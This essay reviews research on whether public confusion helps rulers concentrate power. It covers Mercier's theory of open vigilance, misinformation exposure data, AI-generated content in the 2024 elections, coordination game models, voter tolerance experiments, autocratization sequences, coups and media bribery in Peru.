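Several psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers think the public is much harder to confuse than most people suppose. If they are right, rulers who try to gain lasting power by confusing the public will usually fail early on, because the public won't become confused.

### Why Mercier thinks most mass persuasion fails

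The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier set out the best-known version of this argument in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued from evolution that communication lasts only if both speakers and listeners gain from it on average. If early humans had believed whatever they heard, others would have exploited them so often that they would have done better to stop listening. Humans rely on what others tell them far more than chimpanzees do, so Mercier concludes that they must also be good at checking it.

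He calls these checks "open vigilance". People first compare a claim with what they already believe and tend to reject it if the two clash. A good argument or a trusted source can still change their minds. How much people trust a speaker depends on whether the speaker is likely to know the truth and has a reason to tell it, which is why people don't trust even their own brother about his cards in a poker game. In experiments, people guess the length of the Nile and then see someone else's guess. On average, they move their own about a third of the way towards it. People change their minds more readily when someone demonstrates the correct answer to a logic puzzle, even if they were sure of their own answer.

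Propaganda and advertising rarely offer either a good argument or a trusted source. The audience knows little about the sender's competence, distrusts the sender's motives and has no time to hear a full argument, so the message works mainly on people who already agreed with it. Coercion doesn't help much either. During the Korean War, captors starved and beat prisoners and made them read Mao for hours, but according to Mercier they made almost no real converts. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), he describes people as "largely immune to mass persuasion". He also rejects the old explanation that oppressed people don't rebel because they have absorbed their rulers' ideology.

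The evolutionary argument shows that listening to others has benefited people on average, which can be true even if a good deal of deception succeeds. A Traditions of Conflict review of *Not Born Yesterday* agrees that people are discerning but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. Freethink reports that Mercier himself once gave 20 euros to a stranger who claimed to be a doctor in need of a taxi.

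Politics may also be where vigilance is weakest. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that people check a claim less carefully when being wrong would do them little harm. He distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide what people do, from reflective beliefs, which people may hold just as confidently but seldom act on. For example, someone who has seen their boss shredding evidence is frightened and keeps quiet, while someone who says the CIA planned the September 11 attacks shows no fear of the CIA. Voting, however, is an easy way to act on a reflective belief. A voter who is wrong about the constitutional court suffers almost no harm from the error, because a single vote hardly ever decides an election, but millions of such errors can decide one. Mercier accepts that false beliefs can do great harm to society even when they do none to the believer.

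### How much false content people see

Estimates of how much false content people see often leave out how much else they see. According to *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but those posts made up about 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Untrustworthy websites received 5.9 percent of Americans' visits to news sites around the same election, and fake news sites made up only 0.1 percent of their media diet when researchers included television. Americans, by contrast, estimate that 65 percent of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

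Even these averages overstate what a typical person sees, because a small minority accounts for most of the exposure.

| Content | Period | Group | Group's share of all exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian influence accounts on Twitter | 2016 US election | 1% of users | 70% |
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter | 2016 US election | 1% of users | 80% |
| Extremist channels on YouTube | July to December 2020 | 6.3% of users | 79.8% |
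| Vaccine-sceptical content | 2016 to 2019 | Under 1% of Americans | 85% |

Most people who consume fringe content go looking for it. When the far-right site Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, its users moved to similar sites, and total consumption of fringe content did not noticeably change. Only 0.4 percent of YouTube's recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. The researcher David Rothschild told Undark in *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people to come to YouTube for baking videos and end up on Nazi websites. In a large experiment, researchers replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. The users saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

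*Scientific American* described a "vigorous debate" among academics about how serious the problem is, and cited another *Nature* commentary that called online misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think. The figures are also limited because most of the studies classify whole websites as trustworthy or not, which means they count accurate articles on untrustworthy sites as misinformation and miss false articles on trustworthy sites.

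Almost all the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect people elsewhere to see more false content, particularly where governments restrict the press. They cite expert surveys suggesting that government disinformation has grown more in countries becoming autocratic than in those becoming democratic. This is a serious gap for the study of power concentration, because much of the historical evidence on how elected leaders dismantle democracy comes from countries such as Turkey and Venezuela.

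### Supply, demand and the elections of 2024

Responding to early fears about generative AI (systems that produce text, images and sound), Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that false content had never been scarce, which limits the damage that making it easier to produce could do. Extra supply increases consumption only if people want more falsehoods than they can already find. Falsehoods are free online, most of them go unnoticed, and people have limited attention. Differences in demand matter more than differences in supply. For instance, conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find online in different countries but are more popular in more corrupt ones.

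Simon, Altay and Mercier expected better fakes to make little difference, since most people rarely see any and AI could improve reliable journalism too. Drawing on earlier research, they estimated that the appeal of misinformation would have to increase 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable content for AI to help misinformation more overall. They expected personalised messages to have limited effects because the main cost is reaching people, which AI does not make cheaper.

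The elections of 2023 and 2024 were an early test of this forecast, and *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews the results. In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the French and European elections combined. Meta said that AI-generated material made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the 2024 elections.

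Slovakia's 2023 election is the best candidate for an exception. Two days before the vote, a fake recording spread that seemed to implicate the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Nobody knows how many votes the recording changed. Simon and Altay think that distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia probably explain both the result and the recording's popularity.

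They also point to research on ordinary campaigning. A meta-analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters were each shown an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect.

The forecast held up well on the amount of AI-generated misinformation. Its accuracy on the effects is less certain, because fact-checkers can count only the fakes they notice. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on the elections but not subtler ones. Some of the forecast's assumptions are also out of date. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote that language models hold no direct information about their users, and they set aside chatbots that form relationships with people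 as entirely speculative. By 2025 ChatGPT and Gemini could remember users' preferences, and Simon and Altay devoted a section to relationships with AI.

They also cited early evidence that AI might persuade best when the facts support it. *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (LSE, 2025) and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) have since reported experiments that make that evidence less reassuring.

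A more recent sceptical paper, *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), still predicts that most people will follow little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will be hard to achieve at scale. It makes an exception for states that control AI development, because they could build the regime's preferred narratives into the technology. It also expects AI to make monitoring and producing content easier for groups with few resources.

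### Trusted liars and small audiences

Much of the sceptics' evidence concerns strangers, such as foreign trolls, obscure websites and advertisers. But a ruler's supporters already trust the ruler, and television reports what the ruler says. Budak and colleagues identify the mainstream media as a key way false claims reach a broad audience, and say that these claims often start with political elites. Open vigilance protects people less against someone they trust, because trust is one reason they accept implausible claims. It still offers some protection, and Simon and Altay cite evidence that voters stop following their party when its position goes too strongly against their own interests.

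The protection also depends on institutions that a ruler can attack. Simon, Altay and Mercier credit journalists, fact-checkers and experts with keeping misinformation rare in rich democracies. If the government in the invented country bought the main newspapers and broadcasters, its false claims would come from outlets that most people still considered mainstream. A study that counted visits to obscure websites could then find very little misinformation even though the government was misleading nearly everybody.

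Simon and Altay list attacks on journalists, intimidation of election officials and restrictions on voting as more pressing threats than AI-generated content. Their position is close to the view that force and organisation decide the outcome, although a captured press also makes it easier to mislead people.

A small audience for false content could also matter, depending on who is in it. One percent of an electorate of ten million is 100,000 people, who would decide only a very close election but could fill a militia or take over a political party's local branches. Five judges would be a majority on a court of nine. The exposure figures don't show how many of the heaviest consumers are officials, officers or party organisers. Budak and colleagues want better data on fringe groups for a similar reason, citing evidence that links social media to hate crimes and civil unrest. But many people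 in this small audience held extreme views before they found the content, so it may do more to organise them than to convert them.

### Hadshar's reply

Qureshi raised research by Mercier and others in her interview with Hadshar for 80,000 Hours. Hadshar agreed that people have worried about every new information technology, and that tools for checking facts will improve along with tools for persuasion. She said it could all turn out fine, but she does not expect people to keep getting most of their news from mainstream outlets. She thinks events and new material will come so fast that people will need AI systems to decide what deserves their attention.

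Qureshi objected that people don't trust AI very much, and that few ChatGPT users would expect impartial answers about OpenAI, the company that makes it. Hadshar replied that people could have dismissed everything on the internet too, but instead developed habits for deciding what to believe there. If AI systems were bad enough, people might refuse to use them, but she is more worried about a bias too slight to put them off.

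So far there is only a little evidence of the change she expects. Simon and Altay say that 5 percent of people used generative AI to get news in 2024 and 7 percent in 2025, and they expect the share to grow. They accept that an AI company might manipulate its own system for political reasons, but think that all but the subtlest attempts would be discovered and cause a backlash. Both sides therefore leave open the possibility of a slight bias that lasts for years.

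The sceptics' figures on web traffic and campaign advertising are also weak evidence of how journalists and judges form their beliefs, and Hadshar thinks these groups may matter more than the general public. Journalists and judges probably check claims more carefully than most people, but there are few of them, so a mistake they shared could do much more damage.

### Refusing the truth, or keeping quiet about it

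The scepticism that makes people hard to fool can also make them reject accurate information. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false but too sceptical of true news. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that this rejection of accurate information is the main problem today. People who refuse vaccines or believe that a fair election was fraudulent have usually heard the correct version and rejected it.

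Dismissing true reports could matter more than believing false ones, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose someone reads 1,000 reports, 950 true and 50 false, and rejects 90 percent of the false ones and 20 percent of the true ones. They believe 5 false reports and dismiss 190 true ones. If one of those 190 is a genuine recording of a minister explaining a plan to take over the courts, the reader's caution helps the minister.

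Simon and Altay would answer that people judge a recording mainly by its source. A poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC is more convincing than a polished one from an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. In the invented country, this would help only if government and opposition supporters still trusted the same broadcaster.

A society can also fail to act when hardly anybody believes anything false. Mercier's book uses the example of Pakistan. As he and his interviewer describe it, everyone there knows that the intelligence services commit crimes, but people don't organise conferences about it because they expect to be killed. Their silence may also hide how many others would be willing to act, as in Tunisia before the Arab Spring. But fear alone could explain the silence, and a ruler who can frighten people that much has less need to confuse them.

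## Whether citizens must see a power grab, and agree on it, to stop it

Public understanding may still matter even when everyone knows that a ruler is breaking the rules and nobody resists. People may stay silent because they are afraid, because they are waiting for one another to act, because the ruler has wronged somebody else, or because they prefer this ruler to the opposition. Political scientists have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to separate these explanations.

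### Wronging one group at a time

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) treats the protection of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. A ruler faces two groups, A and B, and can respect the rights of both or violate the rights of one or both. Each group then decides whether to challenge the ruler. A group loses something by challenging, even if the challenge fails, and only a joint challenge can reverse a violation.

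Some invented payoffs show what follows. Each group normally gets 10 a year. Wronging a group moves 4 from that group to the ruler, and a challenge costs each challenger 1. The ruler gets 2 a year for governing, plus whatever they take, and nothing after losing office. If the ruler wrongs only A, the payoffs are:

| Who challenges | A gets | B gets | Ruler gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 6 | 10 | 6 |
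| Only A | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Only B | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Both | 9 | 9 | 0 |

B does better by staying out, whatever A does. A knows this, so it doesn't challenge alone. The ruler therefore succeeds even though both groups understand the situation perfectly. A sensible ruler wrongs only one group at a time. If the ruler wronged both at once, each would get 6 if neither challenged and 9 if both did, so each would want to challenge as long as the other did too.

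B has more reason to help if the game repeats every year. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) describes Weingast's solution, in which the groups share an understanding that each will defend the other. If B abandons A, that understanding collapses and the ruler wrongs both groups from then on. If B helps, it gives up 1 this year but saves 4 in every later year. Helping is therefore worthwhile unless B values next year's payoffs at less than a fifth of this year's.

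The ruler could try to buy B off with 3 of the 4 taken from A. B would then give up 4 this year by helping A, instead of 1, and would help only if it valued next year at least half as much as this year. This assumes that B expects the payments to stop, since a group that expected them to last forever would never help. Fearon explains that they probably would stop, because once B has abandoned A, nobody will defend B, and the ruler has no reason to keep paying. In the invented country with the three laws, pensioners who receive a generous rise are in B's position.

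The groups need to agree on what counts as a wrong, but they don't need to share values or agree about who should get what. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that a lasting constitution helps by creating focal points, which are obvious places to draw the line. People choose them because they expect others to choose them too.

But a written text may not be enough, because people can read it differently. Calvert and Johnson (1998), in *Interpretation and Coordination in Constitutional Politics*, give an example in which two players repeatedly decide whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 3. One player thinks they have agreed to cooperate on odd-numbered turns, and the other thinks they agreed on even-numbered turns. Both would be content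 with either version, which would give each an average of 1.5 per turn. But within a few turns each has seen the other break the supposed agreement, and from then on neither cooperates and each gets 1 per turn.

Government and opposition supporters could both sincerely defend the constitution against each other. Shared principles can also restrain a government more than the constitution's text does. Calvert and Johnson cite Hungary in the 1990s, where a governing majority elected with a third of the popular vote accepted a rule that any draft of a new constitution needed much wider support.

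### How elections help citizens coordinate

In Weingast's model, both groups can see everything the ruler does. Fearon drops this assumption. In his model, a ruler keeps some of a country's resources and divides the rest among many citizens, who each see only their own share. The citizens can remove the ruler if enough of them protest.

A citizen who receives too little can protest, but in a large country nobody notices one protester. Fearon shows that if others can see a protest only when more than one person takes part, the only peaceful equilibrium is a dictatorship in which citizens get nothing. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The ruler can safely cheat each citizen, because nobody else would see that citizen protest alone.

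Elections solve this by giving citizens something they can all see. Citizens agree to rebel if the ruler cancels an election, or loses one and refuses to leave. The vote combines what each of them privately knows about the government's performance. As Fearon puts it, the burden of spreading news about the ruler's behaviour moves from individual citizens to the government, which has to hold the vote or face a rebellion. Citizens can then get as much from the ruler as they could if everyone had seen everything.

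Citizens must also have enough to lose. If protesting lowers a citizen's payoff by 18, and they value a payoff next year at 90 percent of the same payoff this year, they will protest only if democracy gives them at least 2 a year. Someone who gets less will stay home however well they understand the situation.

Elections are a good signal when a ruler cancels them or rigs them blatantly. In the invented country, the government instead lets the prime minister's office choose the electoral commissioners and holds the next vote on schedule, so there is no single day when everybody can see that it has crossed the line. The shift Bermeo found, from blatant fraud to executive aggrandizement, fits this weakness in Fearon's solution rather well, although it doesn't show that leaders changed tactics for this reason.

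Doubt about the vote count could weaken the signal too. *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta, 2013) models an election purely as public information about the incumbent's popularity. When the result is highly informative, citizens can coordinate on enforcing it. If half the country thinks the count is fake, the two halves will draw different conclusions from the same result, and each may see the other as breaking the rules. However, Little and colleagues find that less informative elections can sometimes lead an incumbent to leave too.

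Organised groups are another solution, because a trade union or a court can share information among its members and make its protest visible. This helps explain why rulers attack such groups. But Fearon points out that an oligarchy works the same way, with the army, a few industries or some clan leaders holding the ruler accountable to themselves while everyone else gets nothing. The fewer people it takes to remove the ruler, the more each of them can demand. A small group with excellent shared understanding is therefore well placed to concentrate power when the rest of the public is confused.

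### How everyone can know and nobody act

Suppose a government orders a hundred officials to strike opposition supporters off the voting register. The order will fail if 40 of them refuse. Each official will refuse only if they expect at least 40 refusals, because a smaller group would lose their jobs without stopping the order. All hundred know the order is unlawful and would like to refuse it. But each thinks only 25 colleagues know this, so each expects too few refusals and complies.

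A lawyer then writes privately to every official, explaining that all hundred of them know the order is unlawful. Each official now has the right figure but doesn't know that the others received a letter, so each assumes that the others still expect only 25 allies and will comply. All hundred comply again. If the lawyer wrote again to tell each official about the earlier letters, none of them would know whether anyone else had received the new one.

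Reading the letter aloud at a staff meeting would remove all these doubts at once, because everyone would hear it and see everyone else hear it. The officials would then have common knowledge in the strict sense, which no number of private letters could give them.

The announcement makes refusal possible but doesn't guarantee it, because officials who expect their colleagues to comply will comply too. In Fearon's model, too, citizens who see everything the ruler does may all stay passive because each expects the others to. The lawyer would do better to add that everyone who objects should refuse at noon on Friday. Once enough people act, others find it easier to join, since protest usually becomes safer as it grows. Fearon adds that protest may even become fun, citing Ukraine's Orange Revolution.

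The officials also need to be fairly confident that refusing will succeed. Suppose that each refuser gains 5 if the refusal succeeds and loses 10 if it fails, while those who comply get nothing either way. Refusing is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above two thirds. The government only has to keep the officials' confidence below that level, even if none of them believe the order is lawful. It could do this by cancelling the staff meeting or filling the staff forum with messages of support from people who may not exist. If it raised the penalty for a failed refusal from 10 to 45, the officials would need to be 90 percent sure. The more severely a government can threaten to punish failed refusals, the less doubt it needs to create.

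### Voters who cannot tell an autocrat from a reformer

The hundred officials all recognised the order as unlawful, but backsliding is often harder to recognise. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that defenders of democracy are used to looking for obvious threats, such as violent takeovers, and struggle to interpret threats that look legal and democratic. They often disagree about whether there is a threat at all. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard (2021) draws on sixteen cases and identifies three causes of backsliding. One is gradual abuses that "divide and disorient oppositions". The other two, polarisation and the ruler's control of the legislature, don't require anyone to be confused about what the ruler is doing.

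*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models how voters respond when a government passes a reform that could later allow it to violate the rule of law. Voters must decide whether to replace the government without being sure of its intentions. An honest reformer might lower the retirement age for judges to make the courts more efficient, while a would-be autocrat might pass the same law to take control of the vacated seats. Voters who care about the courts can therefore keep a government that goes on to capture the courts, or throw out an honest one.

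In *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2023) ask why people who will be badly harmed by backsliding don't react in time. Suppose that an opposition with 55 percent support needs 50 percent of the vote to win, and that each change to the election rules raises that threshold by 2 points. The opposition can still win after two changes, when it needs 54 percent, but not after a third. A voter who dismisses each change as too small to matter and waits for something worse will react too late. In a review, Grillo et al. classify Luo and Przeworski's model as a theory of electoral manipulation and that of Chiopris and colleagues as a theory of executive aggrandizement.

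How suspicious voters become of a government can depend heavily on whether they see its steps as a pattern. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the government is a would-be autocrat. The government then passes three laws, each of which an autocrat is twice as likely to pass as a reformer. If the voter keeps count and follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, their suspicion rises to 33 percent, then 50 percent, then 67 percent. If they forget the earlier laws and start again from 20 percent each time, it never rises above 33 percent.

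The reliability of warnings matters just as much. Among a hundred governments like this one, 20 are led by would-be autocrats and 80 are not. A newspaper that is right 90 percent of the time correctly warns against 18 of the 20 and wrongly warns against 8 of the 80. Since 18 of its 26 warnings are correct, a warning raises the probability that a government is led by a would-be autocrat from 20 percent to about 69 percent. A newspaper that is right 60 percent of the time correctly warns against 12 and wrongly warns against 32, so its warning raises the probability to only about 27 percent.

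A ruler can therefore benefit from worse information even if nobody believes anything false. Citizens would need six independent warnings from newspapers that are right 60 percent of the time to become more suspicious than a single warning from the better newspaper would make them. Six newspapers that reprint the same agency report count as one warning. The better newspaper's silence is also more informative, lowering suspicion to about 3 percent, compared with 14 percent for the weaker one.

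How readers respond to a newspaper's warnings depends on how reliable they think it is. If the government persuades them that an excellent newspaper is right only 60 percent of the time, the newspaper's warnings will have as little effect as a bad one's. A reader who thinks the newspaper would attack this government no matter what it did will learn nothing from a warning and stay at 20 percent.

How suspicious voters must be before they act depends on what else they want. Suppose a voter rates the harm from an autocrat at 40 and the harm from losing the government's policies at 10. The voter should replace the government once the chance that it is a would-be autocrat exceeds 25 percent, so even the weaker newspaper's warning is just enough. If the voter rates the harm from losing the policies at 30, the chance has to exceed 75 percent. That voter would keep the government even after a warning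 from the better newspaper, and might still be judging the danger accurately.

### Voters who see violations and tolerate them

In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested how many real voters are like this by removing most of the uncertainty. They asked a nationally representative sample of 1,691 Americans to choose between pairs of invented candidates who differed in party, policies and personal background. Some candidates also held undemocratic positions, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party, prosecuting journalists, or closing polling stations in areas that supported their opponents. Respondents could read all of this before choosing.

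On average, taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's vote share by about 11.7 percent. In contests with combinations of party and policy like those in real elections, the loss was only 3.5 percent. A candidate on course for 55 percent of the vote could still win after the smaller loss. Only about 13.1 percent of respondents would vote for the other party to avoid a candidate from their own party who took an undemocratic position. Voters who saw little difference between the candidates' policies punished undemocratic behaviour far more than those who strongly preferred one candidate's policies, which is consistent with the example of the voter with more at stake.

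Choosing between invented candidates has no consequences, so Graham and Svolik also looked at a real election. In Montana in 2017, a Republican candidate for Congress assaulted a reporter on the eve of the vote, after many people had voted by post. They compared postal votes with those cast on election day, and the results again suggested that voters provide only a limited check on undemocratic behavior. Assaulting a reporter is very different from capturing a court, but the case is useful here because voters could not mistake the assault for a reform. In *In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right* (2023), Svolik and colleagues report similar experiments in seven European countries, where tolerance for undemocratic candidates was concentrated among supporters of the illiberal right and people disengaged from politics.

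These results are a serious problem for the claim that voters would stop most power grabs if they knew about them. But Hadshar's thought experiment requires more than knowledge of the power grab, because a voter who knows what a candidate plans to do to the courts may still be wrong about the alternative.

*Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (Alia Braley and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence of this mistake. In a survey of 1,973 Americans, respondents were more willing to subvert democratic norms the more they believed the other party's supporters would do so. They also overestimated how willing those supporters were. In two experiments with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, Braley and colleagues told people how committed their opponents really were to democratic norms. Participants became more committed to those norms themselves and less willing to vote for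 candidates who broke them.

This is Weingast's game with a false belief added. B defends A only if it expects A to do the same in return, so B has no reason to help if it mistakenly thinks that A would abandon it, or would wrong it at the first opportunity. A ruler can exploit this by accusing the opposition of planning to destroy democracy, which could make the ruler's supporters accept openly undemocratic measures as self-defence.

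The finding has held up well in later work. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel and colleagues, 2024), which included 32,059 Americans, found that correcting false beliefs about the other party's views was among the most effective ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices. Druckman and colleagues (2023) found that a similar correction worked on American state legislators, who each have more influence than a voter does.

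All of these experiments measured attitudes or hypothetical choices, and researchers supplied the correction without a rival campaign to contradict it. The corrections reduced tolerance of rule-breaking but didn't eliminate it, so much of that tolerance probably reflects what people want. Corrections also work only where the fear is false. If the other party does intend to capture the courts, accurate information could make people more willing to break the rules first.

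### Telling the failures apart

A failure to resist can be classified by what would have ended it. If people would have acted after learning the truth privately, they lacked knowledge. Examples are the voter who forgot the earlier laws, the reader who distrusted a reliable newspaper, and the partisan who misjudged the other side. If people would have acted only after a public announcement, as the hundred officials might have, they lacked common knowledge.

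If people would not have resisted a power grab even had they seen it and agreed that it was one, the cause was preference or fear. Many of Graham and Svolik's respondents seem to have preferred an undemocratic candidate of their own party to a democratic one from the other. An official who faces prison for refusing an order may detest it, know that everyone else does too, and still not think refusal worth the risk. Better information would do little to change how either the voters or the official act.

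Which failure matters most depends on who has to act. Voters have a secret ballot, so they can vote against the government at almost no risk, whatever others do. A lack of common knowledge is a smaller problem for them, except when they have to guess which of several opposition parties to support. The American experiments suggest that preferences and false beliefs about opponents explain much more of voters' behaviour than a lack of common knowledge does.

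Judges, officials and soldiers have to refuse openly and can lose their jobs or their freedom if they do it alone. They are also more likely than most voters to recognise an unlawful order. A ruler's best strategy against them may therefore be to keep them from knowing who else would refuse, rather than to distort the facts.

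## Information control in past losses of democracy

Hadshar's argument from base rates depends on the claim that control of information mattered in past backsliding and coups. The cross-country studies she cites address the easier question of what governments weaken first, and don't compare rulers who controlled information with rulers who didn't.

### Which checks fall first

Hadshar notes in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* that scholars disagree about which parts of a democracy erode first. *How Democracies Die* (2018), by the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, describes leaders who first capture institutions such as courts and law enforcement, then hamper the opposition with bribes and prosecutions, and finally rewrite the constitution and the electoral system. Hadshar cites Boese and colleagues, however, as finding that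 freedom of expression and civil society usually decline first.

In *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (2022), Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues examined 69 periods of decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021, 62 of which ended in autocracy. They used scores from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that asks thousands of experts to rate countries. Courts and legislatures usually weakened first, then the media and civil society, and finally elections and parties. The researchers had expected the media and civil society to weaken first, partly because democratic governments under attack from extremists often restrict speech themselves. Their 2025 update, *How Autocratization Unfolds*, found the same order as the 2022 study in a set of 63 periods.

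Sato and colleagues compare 31 indicators two at a time. If a country's score for press criticism was higher than its score for judicial independence in more than half of the stages it passed through, they infer that press criticism declined later. Inferring timing from levels can mislead. If judicial independence starts at 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, press criticism starts at 4, and both lose a point in the same year, judicial independence will seem to have declined first.

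The averages also hide much variation between indicators, countries and periods. Harassment of journalists was among the first indicators to worsen. Censorship and repression of civil society came earlier in countries with long experience of democracy than elsewhere, perhaps because leaders facing strong courts begin with easier targets. Since 1994, however, courts have tended to weaken earlier than before, and the media later.

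Other studies count how many countries decline on each measure. *State of the world 2021* (2022) reports that repression of civil society worsened in 44 countries between 2011 and 2021, more countries than for any other indicator, with media censorship second. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025 and counts how many had worsened on each measure since their decline began.

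| What worsened | Countries out of 44 |
| --- | --- |
| Government censorship of the media | 32 |
| Repression of civil society organisations | 30 |
| Academic and cultural freedom | 28 |
| Independence of the electoral authority | 25 |
| Legislature's investigation of the government | 20 |
| Other oversight of the government | 19 |

These figures measure how common each kind of attack is, not the order in which the attacks happen, so they don't establish Nord and colleagues' claim that freedom of expression is often the first "domino" to fall. A government that captured the courts in its first year and censored newspapers in its fifth would count once under each heading.

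The counts are partly circular too. V-Dem identifies countries in decline with an index of electoral democracy that includes freedom of expression but leaves out most judicial and legislative checks. A government that censors newspapers is therefore more likely to put its country in the sample than one that only weakens the courts. This can't be the whole explanation, since Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline* (2026), which uses different ratings, also lists media freedom and personal expression among the freedoms that have declined most, along with due process.

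Rulers may not weaken courts, media, legislatures and elections in any single order. Riedl and colleagues describe four routes to backsliding, and rulers need different things on each. A party with a large majority, as in Hungary, can change the rules for courts and broadcasters in the same year. A president who relies on popular votes, as in Venezuela, may need control of television sooner, while colluding elites may mostly need secrecy. Nord and colleagues found that in the United States in 2025, the score for legislative constraints on the president declined most, falling by a third in a year, while elections were largely unaffected.

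### Why coming first does not mean causing

A government might attack the press first because the press is an easy target, and then capture the courts without relying on public opinion. A landslide might also give a party the votes to do both, in which case the landslide explains the outcome and the order is just how parliament happened to schedule the votes.

Censorship worsened in 73 percent of countries where democracy was declining, but this is evidence for Hadshar's claim only if censorship was less common where governments tried to dismantle democracy and failed. Sato and colleagues come closest to this comparison. They found that checks on government weakened in much the same order in the 62 democracies that broke down as in the seven that survived. The differences they did find fit poorly with Hadshar's claim. In the countries that broke down, legislative oversight and the electoral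 authority's independence were typically damaged early, while press criticism declined relatively early in the countries that survived.

Seven survivors are too few to settle much, and Sato and colleagues acknowledge that outside causes such as a recession might drive both the order and the outcome. Still, the base rates show that would-be autocrats nearly always try to control information at some point, though not that these attempts cause their success.

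### Coups and what officers expect of one another

Coups offer more direct evidence that information can decide who rules. *Seizing Power* (Singh, 2014) draws on interviews with participants in coup attempts in Ghana. Most officers there feared a civil war within the army more than they disliked either side, so the side that most of them expected to win usually did.

Coup plotters head for the radio station to announce that the army has taken over, and they speak as if resistance had already ended. An officer may doubt the announcement and still obey it, because he knows that every other garrison heard it too and may act on it.

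Singh also uses this argument to explain how a coup with overwhelming force behind it can fail. The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB. But the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank, and at the plotters' press conference the acting president's hands shook. Commanders hesitated, and the coup collapsed within three days. By the time of the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, holding one broadcaster was no longer enough. Plotters forced a presenter on state television to read their statement, but President Erdoğan appeared on another channel by video call and told people to go out into the streets.

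About half of all coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded, according to *State of the world 2021*, so competing efforts to shape expectations about who will win could plausibly decide many of them. But plotters need soldiers to believe their announcement, so coups are poor evidence that general confusion helps people take power.

### Radio in Germany, bribes in Peru and television in Russia

Some of the best evidence on elected governments comes from economists who isolated the effect of a broadcaster or found out what a ruler would pay to control one.

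*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses differences in radio reception to study how broadcasts affected support for the Nazis. Some towns had much better reception than others because of hills, distance and transmitter power, which had little to do with the towns' politics. From 1929 the Weimar government broadcast political news slanted in its own favour, and support for the Nazis then grew more slowly where reception was good. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, which put the Nazis in charge of the radio. By the election on 5 March, the effect had reversed and radio was winning them votes.

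Once the dictatorship was in place, radio propaganda helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. It worked best where antisemitism had historically been strong and backfired where it had been weak, much as Mercier's account of persuasion would predict.

Radio clearly changed votes in Germany, but it doesn't explain how the Nazis reached power. Their share of the vote rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 37.3 percent in July 1932, mostly while radio broadcasts opposed them. They gained control of radio when they took office. Even with it, they won only 43.9 percent in March 1933. Parliament then gave Hitler the power to make laws alone, while its Communist members were in prison or in hiding and stormtroopers were in the building.

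Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, filmed himself paying bribes and kept receipts. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) compares the sizes of these bribes. Montesinos paid the owner of a television channel about a hundred times what he paid a judge or a politician. The largest channel received about $1.5 million a month, five times as much as all the opposition politicians he bribed combined. The paper concludes that television was the strongest check on the government, because Montesinos paid the most to remove it.

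They also explain why television cost so much. Montesinos needed only a majority in Congress, so if one politician asked for too much, he could bribe another. But any single channel could expose him to the whole country, no matter how many others he had bought. Rich owners could presumably also demand more than a judge on a modest salary, so the hundred-to-one ratio overstates how much more television mattered. The prices also reflect how much Montesinos believed television mattered, and he may have been wrong.

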